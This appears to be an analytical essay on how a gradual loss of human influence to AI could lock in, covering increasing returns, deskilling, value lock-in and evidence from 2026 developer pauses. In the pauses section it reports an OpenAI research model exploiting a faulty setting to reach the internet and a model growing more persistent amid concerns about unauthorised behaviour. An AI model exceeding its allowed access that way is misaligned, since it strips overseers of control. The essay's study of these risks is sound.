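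## How an unchosen outcome could become irreversible

The fifth premise of the general argument is that people couldn't reverse a gradual loss of influence once they noticed it, because the result would lock in. Lock-in could happen in three ways.

- *Lock-in by increasing returns*: an option becomes more valuable as more people use it, so one option gets ahead and the others can't catch up.
- *Lock-in by dependence*: people lose the skills to manage without something, or stopping would cost too much or interrupt services they can't do without.
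- *Lock-in by design*: someone uses AI to fix certain values, or their own rule, in place.

Only lock-in by design needs an agent who intends it, such as a government, a company or an AI system. The other two kinds can result from local choices alone.

### How early luck can settle a contest

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in by increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagines people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person also benefits from every earlier user of the same technology. If *a* people already use A and *b* people use B, the payoffs might be:

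| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + *a* | 8 + *b* |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

Someone who prefers B will still choose A if 8 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, that is, if A leads by more than two users. Once A leads by three, every new user chooses it and its lead keeps growing, so B never gets another user. The same happens for B if it gets three ahead.

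Until then, each choice is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. On average, nine people choose before one technology wins. Each technology has an even chance at the start, but if A begins with one user, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, and with two users it rises to five sixths. That first user might just be a relative of the inventor. An economist who knew everyone's tastes exactly still couldn't predict the winner, and nobody in the model chooses it, because each person decides only which technology to use.

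Lock-in takes longer if users benefit less from one another. If each user added 0.1 instead of 1, a technology would need a lead of more than 20, and it would take 441 people's choices on average for either technology to get that far ahead. Both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra users eventually run out, as Arthur (1983) notes in an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

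In the model, delay also makes lock-in harder to undo. When A leads by three, a subsidy of just over 1 for each new user of B is enough to win back the people who prefer B. When A leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 998. If it exceeds 1,002, even people who prefer A choose B, and the government has created a lock-in to B instead.

In this example neither technology is better for everyone, but a market can also lock in a worse one. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more for every ten earlier users. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten earlier users. The first person therefore chooses A, and so does everyone after that. Once 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next person, while B is still worth only 4 because it has no users. If those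 90 people had chosen B instead, it would have been worth 31.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. Puffert answered that this works only if the company can foresee how good B will become. AI developers with rich investors can also afford to lose money while they attract users, so the winner's success may be planned. But nobody knows which kinds of AI will be easiest to control after ten years of improvement.

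Arthur's model would be relevant to human control if delegating to AI had increasing returns, so that each company gained more from it as others did the same. Once most shipping lines and insurers use AI agents that settle claims with each other in seconds, an insurer that waits for human signatures becomes harder to work with as more companies automate. If the competition is only between two equally controllable AI products, which one wins makes little difference to human control.

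### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the standard English keyboard, called QWERTY after its first six letters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper often jammed, so Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to keep them apart. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that manufactured the machine, then moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER.

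Other companies soon sold typewriters that didn't jam and had more sensible keyboards. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, typists learned it on Remington's layout, memorising the positions of the keys. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. David says the larger system of machines, typists and schools "was nobody's design".

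David thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself in ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in 1990 and gave a shorter account in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They found that the Navy had measured the two groups of typists differently, which made the QWERTY group's progress look much smaller. Dvorak, who stood to profit from the patent, reportedly ran the experiment. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists, who improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced serious competition. For example,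 in 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a machine with a different layout.

Puffert accepts that switching keyboards wouldn't be worthwhile but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught touch typing. He also cites an estimate by the design expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, instead finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. The keyboard is therefore a reasonable example of history fixing an outcome, but it doesn't serve well as evidence that the outcome was bad.

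Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an outcome isn't really inefficient if correcting it would cost more than it gained. This is sensible advice for an office deciding whether to switch keyboard layouts. It is less reassuring about AI, because people could have good reason to leave in place a situation they would have gone to great lengths to avoid.

Lock-in by increasing returns can end when somebody is able to move everyone at once. Swedish drivers kept left until one morning in September 1967, when the government moved them all to the right. Puffert gives the example of the small coal wagons that British railways kept using long after they were out of date. According to one estimate, larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of those firms had switched. The small wagons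 disappeared only after the state had taken over both the railways and the mines. So increasing returns alone don't make an industry's condition irreversible if a government has the power to change the whole industry, but no such authority exists between countries.

### When people mistake an echo for evidence

Beliefs might lock in through a similar loop. AI systems learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the systems tell them, and the next systems learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI system and a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and people adjust their beliefs in response.

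They go wrong because they treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. They count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the system then learns from their excessive confidence. In the model:

- *N* is the number of participants, including the AI system.
- *λ*₁ is the weight that the system gives to each person's belief.
- *λ*₂ is the weight that each person gives to the system's belief. At 1, people trust it as much as themselves.

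The group locks in a false belief if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left side measures how much the system's confidence grows or shrinks on one trip round the loop. The system passes a share *λ*₂ of its confidence to each of *N* − 1 people, and each of them passes back a share *λ*₁. If the product is above 1, old opinions gain weight on every trip, like feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, and new measurements can't outweigh them. The group becomes increasingly certain of a number that depends on its earliest errors. In simulations, all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 ended on a false value, while the runs with a product of 0.9 moved towards the true one.

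A group of a hundred people would need weights of only slightly more than 0.1 to lock in a false belief, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI system averaged people's beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the group would lock in a false belief only if people trusted the system more than themselves.

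Qiu and colleagues also ran a text-based simulation in which a hundred AI agents started with different opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their opinions, and then revised their own. On all four questions tested, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the agents received no new evidence about the world, and the same small model played both the agents and the authority, so some of the agreement may have come from the model's own biases.

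The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT, held through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the weaker GPT-3.5. It also turned downward on each of three dates when the site switched to an updated model. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two.

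Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An updated model might have been better at certain tasks, which would change what people used it for. The study also measured what people wrote about, and two people can write about the same subject and disagree completely.

The hypothesis mainly describes lock-in by increasing returns, in which a belief gains support because it is already popular, and nobody has to design this loop. Trust in AI also makes people somewhat dependent on it. The mathematical model supports the hypothesis more strongly than the conversations do, since the conversations show at most that variety fell. People could weaken the loop by checking facts elsewhere, and developers could weaken it by training models on evidence that doesn't come from their own users.

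### Skills that people lose or never learn

Several experiments and hospital records now show how people who have used AI perform without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were all experienced. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference.

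*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

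In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers a task that required unfamiliar software tools. Those who could use an AI assistant didn't finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't use one. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than people who let it write the code.

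The Polish doctors may have lost a skill, whereas the students and programmers failed to gain one, and this difference affects whether the loss can be reversed. None of the three studies followed people to see whether they recovered after they stopped using AI, but an experienced doctor would probably need only practice. Research on airline pilots in 2014 found that years of automation had left their hand-flying a little rusty but mostly intact, though they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was. Someone who never learned a skill needs a teacher, and there may be none left once the last experienced generation retires.

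Organisations can also recover lost knowledge, though it can be slow and expensive. In the 2000s the United States needed to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, for the first time since the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the problems had cost $69 million and delayed work on the warheads by at least a year. The scientists eventually succeeded, but they had laboratories, money and a warhead that still worked in the meantime.

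A company can have good reason not to pay to reverse a change. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of notes, people are better off staying with an inferior technology unless the present value of the gain from switching exceeds the cost. Suppose Marlow, the invented cargo insurer, would gain $2 million a year by bringing back human underwriters. If it discounts future money by 10% a year, that gain is worth $20 million today. Rehiring them would cost $5 million now, but the cost rises by $3 million a year as people retire and records go out of date. After five years the cost reaches $20 million, and from then on the board should leave the agents in charge, even if nobody ever decided to make the change permanent.

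Dependence is even harder to undo when stopping would hurt other people. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, which they could do because they still knew what the passes had to contain. A government that wanted to switch off an AI system running hospitals or electricity grids would have to cause that kind of disruption deliberately. It might reasonably delay, and the next government would find the system even harder to switch off.

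These studies support the claim that people can lose skills, or fail to learn them, within months or even hours. They don't show that a whole society would be unable to recover. The Turkish experiment also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI, which schools and employers can change.

### Fixing values in place

Lock-in by design could last much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a particular human. It says little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

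Their argument begins with how views could be stored. A constitution doesn't record what its writers would have thought about an invention they never imagined, but an AI system that knew their views in detail could answer questions about it. People could also copy such a system almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data had an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000.

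The institution would also have to keep acting on its values. AI systems might change as they learned about the world, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever an important decision came up. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If a line of thought kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid them to pursue it, even if this stopped philosophy altogether.

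Finally, the institution would have to survive what has brought down past governments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four causes: foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours different values, and rebellion. A dominant institution with loyal AI soldiers and officials could guard against all four. It would have no foreign rivals, its AI systems wouldn't age, and it could watch people closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival power. Longer lives for human rulers might matter less, since one analysis the authors cite suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

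The argument about storage is the strongest part. Copies can protect data against random damage, but not against a mistake they all share. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that people could give AI the right values initially or prevent every kind of drift. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution, or that it would already dominate the world. Such an agreement would be a choice of outcome, so this version of lock-in can't support the claim that nobody chose the result.

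However, they also describe a more gradual route. A government might first invest only enough to stay stable for a few decades, then extend this to a few centuries. Perhaps no one would ever decide to fix society's values for good. They also think that values might settle down with little effort, and without anyone designing the outcome, once people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing and AI served every goal equally well.

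In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and people would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions before they understood them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe ways to lock in values short of world domination. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, and the systems might keep enforcing it even if both countries came to regret it. Parents might use future technology to make their children's religious beliefs almost impossible to change. In both cases people would choose to make something permanent but might not foresee the consequences. The treaty example also complicates the hope that AI could help competitors bind one another, because nobody could correct an unbreakable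 agreement that turned out to be a mistake.

### Whether selection and lock-in can both happen

The premises about competition seem to conflict with the premise about irreversibility, because selection works only while competitors differ, and lock-in ends or suppresses those differences.

Selection can come before lock-in. Selection among insurers ends once only those that delegate most to AI are left. For the outcome to be irreversible, something else must then keep out new companies that use human underwriters. These companies might find no underwriters to hire, which would be lock-in by dependence, or customers' agents might refuse to wait for human underwriters, which would be lock-in by increasing returns.

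Selection can also help keep an outcome in place when the few companies that try something different fail. Biologists call this stabilising selection. Human babies much smaller or larger than average have historically been less likely to survive, which has helped keep birth weight within a narrow range. The insurance industry could stay automated for the same reason, even if someone founded a human-run insurer every year.

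The two processes can also operate at different levels. The QWERTY layout has hardly changed for over a century, while keyboard makers have competed and many have disappeared. Similarly, the whole economy might be unable to function without AI while AI systems and the companies that use them kept competing. A world government could make a constitution permanent and let businesses compete under it.

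Under increasing returns, however, a technology can win without having been better at the start. In a passage that the blog Snarkmarket quotes, Arthur compares such competition to the "founder effect" in genetics, in which a small group of settlers happens to carry certain genes and passes them on to a whole population. Someone who explains the spread of AI by early luck therefore can't also treat that spread as proof that delegating to AI was more productive.

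An argument can't consistently claim both that competition will produce a single AI system no rival can ever threaten and that this system will have to stay ruthless or lose to its rivals. The second claim requires rivals that the first rules out. A consistent version would say that competition made the system ruthless and that its values then stayed fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's account can take this form, since they expect races to favour the least scrupulous actors and new technology to help the winners entrench themselves.

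The order of events also affects who is responsible. A company or government that has outlasted its rivals can't blame competition if it leaves decisions to AI. To excuse itself, it would have to show that it no longer had people who could make those decisions, or that the AI no longer followed its instructions.

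## What evidence would tell selection from choice

A company with rivals can blame them for its haste, and sometimes it will be right. To check, an observer needs evidence that would look different if the company had simply wanted to hurry. AI's continued progress is weak evidence because it is likely either way. Suppose AI had a 95% chance of continuing to improve if competition drove it, and a 90% chance if people deliberately chose it. Seeing it improve would multiply the odds in favour of competition by 95/90, or about 1.06. An observation with an 80% chance under competition and a 20% chance under deliberate choice would multiply them by four.

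### Five tests

Five questions could produce more useful observations.

- *Pace*: when one actor slows down, does the total pace hold?
- *Turnover*: does change come from winners displacing losers, or from decisions inside organisations that survive?
- *Cost*: does restraint cost those who practise it?
- *Common rule*: does conduct change when a rule binds everyone?
- *Records*: do memos, minutes and messages show deciders with real alternatives?

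| Test | Selection | Race incentives | Gradual disempowerment | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Holds, because others take the slower actor's place | Holds if rivals would race anyway, falls if they hurried only out of fear | Automation continues, because other employers carry on | Falls, unless others also want speed |
| Turnover | Mostly displacement | Decisions inside, often soon after a rival's move | Decisions inside, even without rivals | Decisions inside, with no rival's move to prompt them |
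| Cost | Lost customers, money or staff | Deciders expect a high cost, rightly or wrongly | Higher running costs, because people cost more than machines | May be low |
| Common rule | Changes gradually, as organisations suited to the rule grow | Changes quickly, and many welcome the rule | Changes only if the rule protects human work or influence | Those who want speed oppose or evade the rule |
| Records | Nobody need have considered the result | Deciders considered slowing down but feared their rivals | Many small decisions, none about the total | Deciders foresaw the result, could have refused, and preferred it |

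The turnover test states in words what the Price equation does, which is to separate the displacement of firms from change within them. The pace test is easy to misread. If a rival slows down because the leader has, it was responding to the leader, as in the version of the two-developer game where trust matters, and selection doesn't explain that response. If the rival carries on, it may fear losing, or it may prefer to move fast.

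More than one account can be true at once. A developer might hurry because it fears rivals, while a hospital with no competitor within fifty miles might replace its receptionists with AI to save money.

### Two developers that slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The company has argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little. Downes's commentary, also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), quotes the company's view that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is".

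Nine months later Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects.

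OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

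The overall pace of progress seems to have held. Less than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the earlier trend. But Epoch AI, which runs the index, estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which is less than half a point in 11 days. Anthropic had presumably also done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before OpenAI paused. The record is therefore very weak evidence about what happens when a leading developer stops for a year.

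Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, but thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland also notes that Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime. That could account for much of the gap between the estimate and the lost six weeks, so the estimate isn't proof that rivals would replace Anthropic's lost work. It is also a model's output, not an observation of how rivals behave.

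The same group has estimated the effects of other kinds of restraint.

| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before each new model can help improve later ones | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60 to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
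| A 15% cap on computing power for research on capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The last estimate, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is rough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result broadly agrees with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the project's model.

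If these estimates are roughly right, the effect of slowing down depends heavily on what a company stops doing. A developer that chooses a restraint with little effect on the pace can't cite that small effect as evidence that nobody controls the pace.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that restraint by American companies would also hold back Chinese ones, which train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American models and algorithms. If American models were worse, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This seems right for developers that follow closely behind, and it means that replaceability between the two countries is well below 100%. It is less reassuring if the followers could do the research themselves and copy only because copying is cheaper.

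### How rivals responded

OpenAI's leaders had been saying for weeks that they wanted company in slowing down. At a staff meeting in early September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

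OpenAI's September pause began about a week after that essay. It looks like the response that the trust version of the game predicts, but the company was dealing with a security incident and gave that as its reason. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service, so it may have had other uses for the machines the pause freed.

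On the day that Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where to set the first limit, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. A rival could have published this proposal whether it wanted to slow down or only wanted to look willing.

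Restraint did not obviously hurt either company. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it hasn't had to show what it lost. Amodei has called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed less worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. This counts against the idea that investors immediately punish any developer that slows down, but it is weak evidence too, because the shares had fallen sharply the week before and one morning's trading can have many causes.

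Restraint may bring some advantages. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. Amodei compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which makes it an unplanned process that favours caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Mowshowitz also objects that a company has to race in order to lead by example, and that this draws others into both races.

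The clearest sign of race incentives so far is that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first. The company will therefore accept a wait four to six times longer if its rivals have to wait as well, as a developer would if it wanted to slow down but feared losing its place. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, but fear of rivals would produce a short wait.

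There are other explanations. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and a leader may want a slowdown because it makes overtaking harder. Requesting a strict law also doesn't restrict a company unless the law passes, which may never happen. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the six-week delay wasn't a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replies that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators with access to the company's records could settle whether the pause was real, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

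All of these changes came from decisions inside companies that survived, not from the failure of a cautious developer, so the turnover test gives little sign of selection among frontier developers.

### What the developers say about their own choices

Public statements are a poor substitute for private records, but some are revealing. Amodei writes that the size of the danger from AI depends largely on what developers and governments choose to do. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, Anthropic has no real alternative, but calling it undesirable means the company has judged the alternative and rejected it, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and partly because of AI's potential benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed safe AI was impossible, which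 implies that it can stop.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* combines similar claims. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that "we must make deliberate choices" about the world they want to build. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. People who value competition for its results can't treat it purely as something that happened to them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, makes the point sarcastically by wishing that somebody were in a position to act.

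Critics have also held Anthropic responsible for its choices. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitments. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

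The statement shows what its signatories think of Anthropic's conduct, but not what the company's leaders believed would happen if they kept the commitments. The February decision fits race incentives well, because a promise to pause alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close. It fits deliberate choice equally well, because a company that wants to lead would also rather not have such a promise. The announcement of the delay came twelve days after the statement, and public pressure might have contributed. But Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

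### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

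Moonshot held something back and still came first, whereas under Premise 3 those who hold back lose ground. But Moonshot didn't hold back much. Its previous model scored 33% on the same test, so the company gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. Most customers also have no use for an AI system that can break into computers, so success hardly depended on this trait, which means the selection gradient was small. A company that gave up a sixth of its model's gain in programming might fare very differently.

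Topping an index isn't the same as winning customers or revenue, either. Moonshot may have been so far ahead that it could absorb a small loss, or its reputation with governments and large companies may have improved. Each of these explanations is compatible with a deliberate choice and hard to reconcile with competition so intense that developers can't hold back at all.

The case looks worse on the pace test. Bogaart and colleagues report that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Moonshot's restraint may have kept its own model from making the problem worse, but people who want an open-weight model for hacking can use somebody else's. Moonshot gave up little by holding back, and its restraint had a limited effect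 on the overall problem.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Nuclear weapons have a longer record. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), the political scientist Ariel Levite counted nearly twenty states since 1945 that had started on the path to nuclear weapons and then turned back, which he called nuclear reversal. They include Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Taiwan, as well as South Africa, which built several bombs and then dismantled them. Only ten states are known to have built nuclear weapons.

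Levite chose the cases by their outcome, including only states that turned back. Such a sample can show that restraint is possible and how it came about, but not how often states that face the same temptation resist it. Estimating that rate would require listing every state with the motive and the means, including those that went ahead and those that never began. It's also hard to know when a reversal is complete. Levite describes "nuclear hedging", in which a state stops short of a weapon but keeps the ability to build one fairly quickly.

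These states did well on the cost test. All of them survived without a bomb, and Sweden became one of the richest countries in the world. But South Korea and Taiwan had American protection, and the United States pressed both of them hard to stop. Their payoffs had changed, which is how race incentives would explain their restraint. Sweden is a better example of choice. Its politicians and generals argued about the bomb for more than a decade, partly in public, and the debates show that its leaders had two real options. The country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

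Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons did nothing to slow the arms race between the superpowers, whose combined arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. A country that isn't in the lead may make a real choice to hold back and still have almost no effect on the worldwide total.

Restraint has sometimes worked among direct competitors. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers around the world appear to have complied, although they were competing for discoveries. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. But the pause lasted less than a year, and few companies had money at stake.

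Biological weapons show why a common rule may fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. An observer who looked only at signatures would have concluded that the rule had changed everyone's conduct. Historians attribute part of the Soviet programme to a belief that the Americans were cheating too, which would be a race incentive. Some Soviet officials also wanted the weapons and the budgets that came with them. The same conduct therefore fits both explanations, and only the records help to tell them apart.

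### Measuring human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several ways to measure whether people are losing influence.

- *Economy*: labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision.
- *Culture*: the share of widely read or watched material that comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are.
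- *State*: how complex laws have become, how far AI shapes policy and legal decisions, and whether voting still changes outcomes.

Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to find. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The gap between 49.6% and the long-run figure of about 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* is not evidence of a collapse, because measures near 60% usually include an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from work, which the 49.6% leaves out.

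AI need not be the cause. The share had been falling for years before companies used AI much, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. The boom in data centres could lower the share even if no worker lost a job, because gross income includes the money that companies need to replace worn-out or outdated equipment, and AI chips go out of date quickly. The share also doesn't measure who makes decisions, since a country could pay its workers generously to carry out an AI system's instructions.

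Economists have already applied the turnover test to labour's share. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and co-authors, examined American industries from 1982 to 2012 and found that the decline came mainly from the growth of companies that spend relatively little of their revenue on workers. Labour's share changed much less within a typical company. This is a clear example of displacement, and it shows that selection among firms can move the quantity that *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests watching. The data predate modern AI, but researchers could repeat the calculation for the 2020s to check whether companies that use AI heavily are growing, or whether ordinary companies are cutting their own payrolls.

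In October 2026 the frontier developer Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But "steer" might mean designing the change or just typing one sentence and approving the result. The other 12% could be trivial updates or important parts of the system.

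It also matters why people are still involved. AI may not be good enough to work alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Alternatively, the company may require a person's approval whatever the AI can do. The 88% should fall as models improve if ability is the reason, but if policy is the reason, it should stay high until somebody chooses to change the policy. A single figure can't distinguish between these explanations, but quarterly figures could if they were compared with the dates of new models and new rules.

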